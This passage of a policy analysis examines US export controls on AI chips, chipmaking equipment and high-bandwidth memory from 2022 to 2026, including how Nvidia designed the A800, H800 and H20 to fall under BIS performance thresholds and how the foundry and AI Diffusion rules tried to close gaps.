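BIS released that rule on October 7, 2022, together with new controls on chipmaking equipment, and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later. The rule created the codes 3A090 and 4A090. Exports to China under either code now needed a license, and BIS would normally refuse it. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

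- Data transfer: it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to ordinary working memory.
- Processing power: its speed multiplied by bit length, much as in today's total processing performance, came to at least 4,800.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip works on. Many AI chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying the operation rate by bit length gives the same score either way. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters had to use the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which doubles their advertised speed, but only the rate without skipping counted.

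Nvidia advertised 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the A100, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, about 4 percent over the limit. The chip had twelve high-speed links of 50 GB/s each, for a total of 600 GB/s, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the server added about 64 GB/s. It met both conditions, so it needed a license.

On November 7, 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described it as the first reported attempt by an American company to make an advanced processor for China under the new rules. The A800's high-speed links carried 400 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* relayed reports that nearly all its other main specifications matched the A100's, so its score was also 4,992. The A800 needed no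 license because its total transfer rate, including the server connection, was about 464 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s threshold.

eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase addressed a part of the rule that also covered chips a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s. The spokesperson added that production had begun in the third quarter. The third calendar quarter ended a week before the rule came out, and the third quarter of Nvidia's financial year ended three weeks after. Whichever the spokesperson meant, Nvidia had almost certainly begun work on the A800 before the rule came out, when it had only the letter to go by.

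Customers lost little by using the A800 instead of the A100. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. The A800's links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600, so each transfer takes 50% longer. If a job on A100s spent a fifth of its time on these transfers, moving it to A800s would lengthen it by about a tenth. Engineers can hide some of that delay by running calculations during the transfers.

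The gap widened in the spring of 2023, when Nvidia released the H800, a version of the H100 for China. TechPowerUp put its transfer rate at 300 GB/s, against 600 for the H100 model for standard server slots, and warned that large training jobs would run more slowly. Other accounts gave 400 GB/s, against 900 for the fastest H100. But the H800 kept the H100's score of about 15,800. Nvidia could now sell in China, without a license, a chip with three times the processing power of the one the August letter had stopped. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

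BIS did not explain why it had made data transfer a condition. A likely reason is that the condition kept the rule from covering video game hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale five days after BIS released the rule. It scored about 5,300, more than the A100, but had no high-speed links. The transfer rate was a reasonable way to tell a data center chip from a gaming card, but a poor limit because a manufacturer could turn off a third of a chip's links and change nothing else.

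### Supercomputers and chips made abroad

The October 2022 rule had two further parts that did not depend on the transfer rate or applied beyond American factories.

BIS also imposed an end-use control on supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a 4,000-square-foot room with a ten-foot ceiling. A seller who knew that a chip was going into such a machine needed a license even if the chip fell below the thresholds in 3A090. In principle this covered the A800 and H800. About 3,000 H800s would reach the 32-bit limit, so some of the clusters that Chinese internet companies were building may well have qualified as supercomputers. Nvidia continued to sell to those companies.

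BIS required little investigation from sellers. When a commenter asked for a published list of supercomputer projects, BIS replied that it would keep adding names to the Entity List. It encouraged exporters to get statements from their customers but did not expect one from every computer user in China. In 2022, BIS had forecast that the chip codes would add 1,600 license applications a year and the new end-use section would add five.

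The other part, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, did not require a listed buyer, unlike the Huawei rules of 2020. It therefore covered any chip at the 3A090 level that a foundry made for China with American tools. BIS also required a license to send the design of such a chip out of China if a Chinese company had developed the design with certain American software. It advised foreign companies receiving a design to confirm that the sender had a license. BIS justified the requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting China's military.

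Chinese designers reacted much as Nvidia had. Biren, a Shanghai company that relied on TSMC to make its BR100 processor, reduced the chip's stated transfer rate from 640 GB/s to 576. BIS put Biren on the Entity List a year later.

The October 2022 rule also added footnote 4, which applies a broader direct product rule, to the entries of 28 organizations already on that list. They included the supercomputing centers that BIS had cut off from Intel's chips in 2015.

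### The formulas of October 2023

BIS announced a new version of the chip rule on October 17, 2023. It had learned from press reports, public comments and intelligence agencies that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS did not name the chips, but Fortune (2023) connected the new rule to Nvidia's "clever tweak" to the A100 and H100. BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test, so turning off links no longer kept a chip outside the limits. It also replaced the old score with two measures.

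Total processing performance (TPP) is the old score with a more careful definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and most of an AI model's computation consists of these operations. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

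The care was necessary because the 2022 text was ambiguous. Commenters complained that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The 2022 rule also based bit length on the longest input or output of an operation. The A100 multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits, so on a literal reading its score could have been four times as high. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

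The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes every logic die made with the three-dimensional transistors that all advanced factories use. The new version of 3A090 combined the two measures in four tests and covered any chip that met at least one of them.

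| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

BIS regarded the data center chips in paragraph a as the greatest danger and would normally refuse to license them for China. Paragraph b covered weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. BIS created a license exception for these weaker chips called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter to China had to notify BIS before the first shipment, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether the exporter could use the exception.

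Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers were outside 3A090 if their TPP was below 4,800. Above that, exporters could use the same notification procedure. These provisions were now the only protection for gaming cards, since the transfer rate no longer excluded them. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, exceeded the 4,800 threshold.

### Why density matters

BIS added the density measure because a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Suppose a designer cuts an A100 into three equal parts and sells each as a separate chip. Each part has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but a data center with three times as many chips has the same total computing power. Splitting the chip does not change its density, however. The A100's die is 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. Each part has a third of the computing power on a third of the area,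 so its density is also 6.04, and it is controlled under 3A090.a.2. Baker McKenzie also explained the measure as a response to this kind of pooling.

A designer could still avoid the rule by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but each unit of that power would cost more. Dividing the A100 into four chips would also work, because each would have a TPP of 1,248 and the rule sets no density limit below 1,600. BIS evidently accepted that buyers could pool chips of that size. Each further division means more chips to buy, house and connect, and more data moving between them.

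The table below applies both rules to Nvidia's main data center chips. It uses the rates Nvidia advertises for 8-bit operations on the fastest version of each chip. The last two columns show whether an export to China needed a license under each rule.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | Yes | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
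| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | No, links too slow | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | Yes | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 300 or 400 (reports differ) | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | No, links too slow | Yes, under a.1 and a.2 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 | No, TPP too low | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which paragraph b.1 begins. The remaining tests start at a TPP of 1,600 but cover only chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's and disabled most of its processing power. Because the formula counts the whole die area, including disabled circuits, this gave the H20 a low density.

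Two smaller data center chips for China were just as close to the limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. Nvidia also introduced the RTX 4090 D for gamers, with a TPP of about 4,700. The specifications of the three data center chips were circulating by the second week of November 2023, before the new rule took effect.

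The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so a company training a large model would need several times as many chips. It was much better at running a finished model. When a language model answers a single user, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it produces, so memory speed usually determines how fast it answers. The H20 could read 4 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35, so reading a 70-gigabyte model takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 21 on the H100. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. BIS had also dropped the transfer rate from the test, so Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the A800's.

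### More countries and the headquarters test

The 2022 chip controls applied to China, and BIS soon extended them to Macau. BIS then learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It was particularly concerned about diversion through countries with AI-related commercial and research ties to China.

The 2023 rule required licenses for exports to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include most countries that the United States regards as risks for military goods, missile technology or arms sales. It exempted countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the groups of close partners. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors on the day of the announcement, mentioned Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as newly covered and Israel as exempt. BIS would normally approve applications for countries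 outside D:5 and refuse those for China and the rest of D:5.

The same rule introduced the headquarters test, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad now needed a license too. The test did not cover rented computing time. BIS only asked for comments on that issue, including on whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities.

### What BIS and the industry argued

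BIS gave military reasons for both rules. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. In 2023 it put more weight on large AI models and their possible uses in combat drones, targeting and cyberattacks. It also argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made it hard to tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one. This was the main argument for restricting chips by performance rather than by buyer.

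BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and answered them without naming the commenters. One commenter argued that China's weapons mostly ran on older, domestically made chips, which the controls would barely affect. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but not of hypersonic missiles or of the supercomputers that help design advanced arms. Another warned that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American companies. BIS said that it shared the concern about acting alone and had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China did not make for itself. That was a fair answer in 2023, but the policy will work only as long as China does not make those items.

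A third objection was that the limit was fixed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. In the 1990s the government had repeatedly raised its computer thresholds as ordinary machines improved. When a threshold stays fixed, the gap between it and the best chips grows. The TPP limit of 4,800 was just below the best chip of 2020, but it was soon less than a seventh of the best available, Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100 and has a TPP of about 36,000. A commenter doubted that the United States could keep up such a policy if it alienated its allies and stopped companies from selling consumer products. BIS promised only to review the numbers regularly.

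The chipmakers' public objections were mostly about lost sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in June 2023 that new limits would cause a permanent loss of opportunities for American industry. In October, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that broad controls by one country would send foreign customers to other suppliers. Nvidia nevertheless told investors that demand elsewhere was strong enough to prevent a meaningful near-term effect.

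Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, once as much as a quarter, had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter was $18.4 billion, so China probably accounted for around $1 billion. In the previous quarter, China and the other newly restricted countries had together brought in about $3 billion. Nvidia had received no licenses for the restricted chips, but it had begun shipping replacements that did not need a license, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

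### Would another kind of rule work better?

Designers built to the published limit every time. The computers just under 2,000 MTOPS in the 1990s, the A800, the H800, Biren's processor and the H20 family all either fell just below a threshold or gave up the feature that the government had chosen to measure. But the A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, while the H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's. Designing to the limit does no harm if the limit is in the right place. The 2022 rule failed mainly because designers could reduce link speed with little loss of performance. The 2023 rule made Nvidia give up much of what a buyer needs for training models, but it did not restrict what a buyer needs for running them.

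A broader standard that describes the kind of chip instead of setting a number would be harder to design around. Part of the 2022 rule worked this way, covering any item elsewhere on the control list that performed as well as a 3A090 chip. Exporters protested that they could not tell what this included, and in 2023 BIS replaced it with nine named codes. The exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centers also depends on judgment, and buyers can exploit it by putting gaming cards into servers. Chinese workshops were doing this with RTX 4090s by the end of 2023. The notification procedure for paragraph b was a more promising compromise, since it let officials look at each product within a range instead of drawing a single line. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to fall just below the range.

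BIS can act faster through private letters than through published rules. It used one in 2022 to stop sales of Nvidia's A100 to China immediately. It did much the same on October 23, 2023, when the government told Nvidia that the new requirements already applied to its most powerful data center chips, more than three weeks before the rule took effect for everyone else. But a letter that contains a performance limit lets its recipient design a chip to fit under that limit, just as a published rule does, and Nvidia had the A800 in production within about two months of receiving one. BIS could avoid this by naming only existing products and waiting to see what the company made next. That might deter a cautious company from designing for the Chinese market at all, and other companies would risk spending money on products that officials might forbid at any time.

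The remaining option is to revise the threshold often. BIS took a year to replace the 2022 test, and by August 2023 the largest Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s. Nvidia needed only weeks to develop specifications that fit the 2023 test, because it was turning off parts of chips it already made. An agency that has to consult several departments and write hundreds of pages of regulations will usually be slower than that. Frequent changes also encourage buyers to stockpile whatever is still legal.

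Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, tried to make up for the delay with a threat. In December 2023 she told chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She was in effect setting a broad standard and promising to revise the rules quickly to enforce it. The threat might have deterred companies if they had believed it. Nvidia went ahead with the H20, and the government did not restrict it until April 2025.

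## Chipmaking equipment, memory and foundries, 2022 to 2025

The performance thresholds limited what Nvidia could sell to China and what a Taiwanese foundry could make for a Chinese designer, but not what a factory in China could make for the domestic market, because no export rule applies to a chip that never leaves the country. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process. TSMC had used a process of the same class for Nvidia's A100, and a factory that can make such a phone chip can also make AI processors.

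But SMIC depended on foreign machines. A chip factory, or fab, deposits thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, prints patterns on them with light (lithography), etches away unwanted material and inspects the result, repeating the cycle dozens of times. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the leaders in deposition, etching and inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research, and ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

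### The equipment rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule required a license to send certain deposition machines to China. It also created an end-use control on fabs that make "advanced-node" chips. Any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary pump, needed a license if the seller knew it was going to such a fab in China. The definition covered three kinds of chips:

- logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
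- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- working memory (DRAM) with a "half-pitch", a measure of how closely a factory packs the memory cells, of 18 nanometers or less

BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before supporting an advanced fab in China, even if every machine in it was foreign. Within days, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese fabs and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. BIS narrowed this rule in October 2023 by exempting individual Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or a close partner country. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the aim as blocking support for advanced Chinese chipmaking while avoiding unintended effects. For example, an American engineer at Tokyo Electron could again service a Japanese machine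 in a Chinese fab, provided the machine and its parts were outside US jurisdiction.

A separate equipment rule in October 2023 covered more machines and extended the controls to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. It also removed the de minimis allowance for some of ASML's lithography machines bound for advanced fabs, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself.

### What Chinese fabs could still buy

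The largest gap was in the allies' rules. Since 2019, the Dutch government had kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more equipment. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the better machines of the previous generation followed in September. But neither country had a close equivalent of the American end-use control or the limits on people. A Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted machine to an advanced SMIC fab and maintain it, while an American competitor could do neither.

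Chinese companies also had months to buy equipment between the agreement and the new rules. In the first half of 2024, as Washington pressed for further limits, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines. Much of this equipment went to fabs making older kinds of chips, and the rules allowed those sales.

The end-use control also depended on the seller knowing what a particular building produced. SMIC made advanced and older chips on the same sites, and Huawei was backing fabs under other companies' names. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that export controls did not apply to all of Huawei's own fabs. Chinese toolmakers were importing parts for machines that could replace foreign ones.

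### The December 2024 rule

BIS tried to close most of these gaps at once on December 2, 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new classification codes and eight revised ones. The biggest change was in jurisdiction. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern kept buying foreign machines that were made with American technology or contained components made with it.

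Under the new rules, an etching machine that a Korean company builds without any American parts can come under US jurisdiction if it contains a single chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS told sellers to treat any chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rules applied, because American tools were very common in chip factories. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so the United States could claim jurisdiction over almost all listed equipment worldwide. BIS also removed the de minimis allowance for listed machines containing American chips.

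BIS created two new foreign direct product rules. One, the equipment rule, covers the most sensitive machines and applies when the seller knows they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. The other covers a longer list of machines, including less advanced ones, and applies if the buyer has a new "footnote 5" next to its name on the Entity List. BIS initially gave this footnote to 16 organizations, including SMIC.

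Both rules exempted most exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. BIS reasoned that these governments belonged to the international control regimes and had the legal power to restrict the equipment themselves. The exemption left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. The table shows which foreign-made machines needed a US license when a seller with no Chinese parent sold them to a footnote 5 buyer. Code 3B993 covers machines, including some lithography machines, that are a step below the most sensitive ones.

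| Shipped from | Seller's headquarters | Machines that need a license |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands or another exempted country | Any | None |
| South Korea | Any | 3B993 only, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel | An exempted country | 3B993 only |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel | Elsewhere, including the United States | The whole footnote 5 list |

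The last row covers the plants that American toolmakers run in Southeast Asia. So the rule did more to stop American companies from supplying SMIC through their foreign factories than to stop Tokyo Electron or ASML, whose sales still depended on their own governments.

BIS announced 140 additions to the Entity List and 14 changes to existing entries the same day, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The additions included Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and Piotech, but not ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM.

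Several of the new warning signs dealt with linked fabs and servicing. If a passage for wafers connects an older fab to an advanced one, the seller must treat both buildings as advanced unless it can show otherwise. A seller must also investigate a new customer whose managers or engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work. BIS clarified that keys that unlock or renew software need a license whenever the software does, so a listed chip designer can't renew its subscription to American design tools without one. BIS also tightened the end-use control on parts for Chinese toolmakers. It dropped a distinction between equipment for making circuits and equipment for packaging them, because buyers could use that distinction to divert parts.

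The rule did little about machines already in China. If a company had shipped a machine to a Chinese warehouse for a particular fab, moving it into that fab later did not count as a new transfer and needed no license under the new controls. Companies had until December 31 to comply with some provisions, including those on footnote 5 (Holland & Knight, 2024). China responded to the rule by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports.

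### High-bandwidth memory

The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips connected by thousands of vertical wires. Manufacturers place the memory beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. An H100 with memory that supplied only 500 gigabytes a second would take 140 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, instead of about 21, and would be idle for most of that time. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all the world's HBM, and BIS said that China's own AI chips relied on imports. A control on memory could therefore hold back Chinese processors even if SMIC made the logic chips.

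The new test divides a stack's speed by its area:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a license for China if its bandwidth density, measured in gigabytes per second per square millimeter, is above 2. A typical stack of the third main generation, HBM3, transfers 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.4. An ordinary memory chip's density is below 0.1. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. As in the 2023 processor rule, using density kept buyers from avoiding the limit by combining smaller units.

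BIS would normally refuse licenses to ship high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies and approve them for foreign companies' plants in China. An exception allowed American and allied companies to send memory stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter to packaging plants in China, under conditions meant to prevent theft. If the finished chips came back to the supplier, the supplier had to count the stacks. If more than 1 percent were missing, it had to stop further shipments until it found out why, and report to BIS if it could not.

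The control covered only HBM stacks that weren't attached to a processor. Attached HBM fell under the rules for that processor, so the H20 could still go to China with 96 gigabytes of it. Chinese companies had also bought large quantities of Samsung's HBM in 2024 because they expected the rule. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights had found older HBM in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C processor. The finding is consistent with stockpiling, but a teardown doesn't show when or how Huawei got the memory.

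BIS had less success defining advanced DRAM. Its 18-nanometer test had let fabs fit much more memory into the same area without meeting the definition. In December 2024, BIS replaced the test with limits on cell area and memory density. The new figures came from a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some of the memory that factories were making, so BIS revised them six weeks later to cover more chips. The minimum density for an advanced chip fell from 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter to 0.20.

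### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the logic die inside, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency equipment company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business with Huawei.

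The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two such dies, so this would be enough for about a million processors before packaging losses. TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C samples as well.

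The 2020 Huawei rule and the 2022 chip rule already covered such a sale, but both depended on what TSMC knew, and TSMC relied on what its customer told it. BIS had warned foundries in 2023 to look more closely at any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. That April, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. No settlement appears to have followed. A fine of that size would be more than three times Seagate's, but the government would probably have to show that TSMC knew, or should have known, where the dies were going.

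### How a foundry decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on January 16, 2025. It made a foundry assume the worst about an unfamiliar customer's chip. The rule also applies to the outside companies that package and test chips. As first written, it took a foundry through these steps:

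1. Check the manufacturing process. If the chip is a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or better, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it is a data center processor controlled under 3A090.a.
2. Check whether the designer is "approved". The rule named 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and the foundry can accept their figures for TPP and performance density.
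3. If not, check whether the designer is "authorized". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of partner countries, have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to provide information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also complete a form with questions about the customer's ownership and possible use of front companies.
4. If the designer is neither, find out who will package the chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or if one of 24 approved packaging companies does so, and the packager attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
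5. If none of this works, treat the chip as a 3A090.a processor and follow all the rules that apply to one, including any license requirement.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. For example, a 300-square-millimeter die on a process that fits 91 million transistors per square millimeter counts as 27.3 billion, which is under the limit, but two of these dies in one package count as 54.6 billion, which is over it. The rule depends on a trusted packager because a foundry that ships loose dies can't know how many will end up in one product.

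This was a better test than asking the customer how fast its chip was, because a foundry knows its own process and can measure a die. The test was also meant to become stricter after April 13, 2026, when a designer could be authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and for no more than 180 days after applying.

The foundry rule relied on a worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion framework, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Foundries could no longer be sure how the rule's presumption applied to a customer in, say, Singapore. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to address custom chip orders from overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) cited a warning from Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, that Chinese companies could place such orders through fronts. A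 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July described the foundry loophole as still open. It acknowledged testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that supplying a Chinese front company was already a violation. That is true only to the extent that it was true of Sophgo, because a foundry that doesn't know its customer is a front may not be violating anything.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, then asked BIS to state that the foundry rule was still in effect (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Morrison Foerster noted that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the rule's presumption.

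### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have fabs in China that depend on American equipment. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. In October 2022 BIS gave the three companies one-year permission to keep supplying their Chinese fabs. It later made the permission open-ended through the validated end-user program, which lets an approved site receive specified goods without individual licenses.

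On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end validated end-user status for the Samsung and SK Hynix fabs in China at the end of the year, and TSMC soon said that its Nanjing fab would lose it too. BIS called the status a loophole because no American-owned fab in China had it. BIS planned to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep operating, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

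Fabs need parts and replacement machines, and applying for a license for each one could have delayed production. In December 2025, the US government instead approved annual licenses for Samsung and SK Hynix covering equipment shipments in 2026. TSMC also received one for its Nanjing fab. The companies kept most of the convenience of the old system but now needed US approval every year, which makes it hard to plan investments in a fab that should run for decades.

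### Objections from allies and toolmakers

American toolmakers objected mainly that they were losing business to foreign rivals. Applied Materials estimated that the October 2022 rules would cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales in its 2023 financial year. Its sales to China still grew, from 28 percent of revenue in 2022 to 37 percent in 2024, because Chinese companies were buying so much equipment for older chips and memory. The complaint about unequal treatment was stronger, and BIS partly conceded it in the December rule by offering case-by-case review for sales to footnote 5 companies if an uncontrolled foreign machine did the same job.

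ASML's chief executives made two other arguments. Peter Wennink warned in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it couldn't buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the restrictions were becoming more economic in motive and harder to justify on security grounds. BIS answered the first argument by noting that China's leaders had sought a self-sufficient chip industry for decades and were already paying for one. This answer is persuasive about Beijing's intentions but less so about Chinese fabs, which had preferred proven foreign machines while they could get them. On motive, BIS gave much the same military reasons as for the chip rules. Those reasons support controls on advanced fabs better than they would support limits on older-chip equipment, most of which American toolmakers and their rivals could still sell.

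Allied governments wanted to set their own export controls. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in August 2024 that his government would weigh ASML's economic interests in any further restrictions, and Japan had to consider Chinese retaliation against its carmakers. In response, the United States exempted countries that could write their own controls. The Dutch government wrote its own in September 2024, taking over the licensing of two ASML models that the United States had controlled the year before. American companies still faced stricter rules on servicing and on sales to particular fabs. The Match Act, a 2026 bill, would press allies to remove this difference.

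## The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

By late 2024 a Chinese company needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips, even through a subsidiary in Singapore, and BIS would almost certainly deny the application. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent needed no license, because the October 2023 rule covered neither country. It could buy 10,000 H100s, and if it was secretly buying for a Chinese customer, BIS might never learn of the sale.

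In January 2025 BIS published a rule that required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close partners and small buyers. Four months later, under a new president, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Trusted data centers

BIS had first tried offering data centers easier access to chips in return for better security. Its validated end-user program already covered some chip factories in China. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license, except China and the rest of Country Group D:5. An approved data center in the United Arab Emirates, for example, could receive chips without a separate license for each order.

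Applicants had to list their customers, describe their security and agree to inspections by US officials. Their governments also had to give the US government assurances about how the technology would be used. Operators of approved data centers had to report their chips, customers and use of computing power twice a year.

The program was voluntary, and it was useful only where a license was already required. A Malaysian data center could buy chips without one, so it had no reason to invite American inspectors in.

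### Three groups of countries

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion five days before President Biden left office and gave exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply. Like the computer rule of 1996, the framework sorted countries by risk.

The most favored group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based there could buy chips without a license after signing a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. Nothing changed for Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS would still normally refuse a license.

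Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Exports to many of these countries had not needed licenses before. Eligibility for exemptions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Swiss bank's London office could not use the exemption for British companies.

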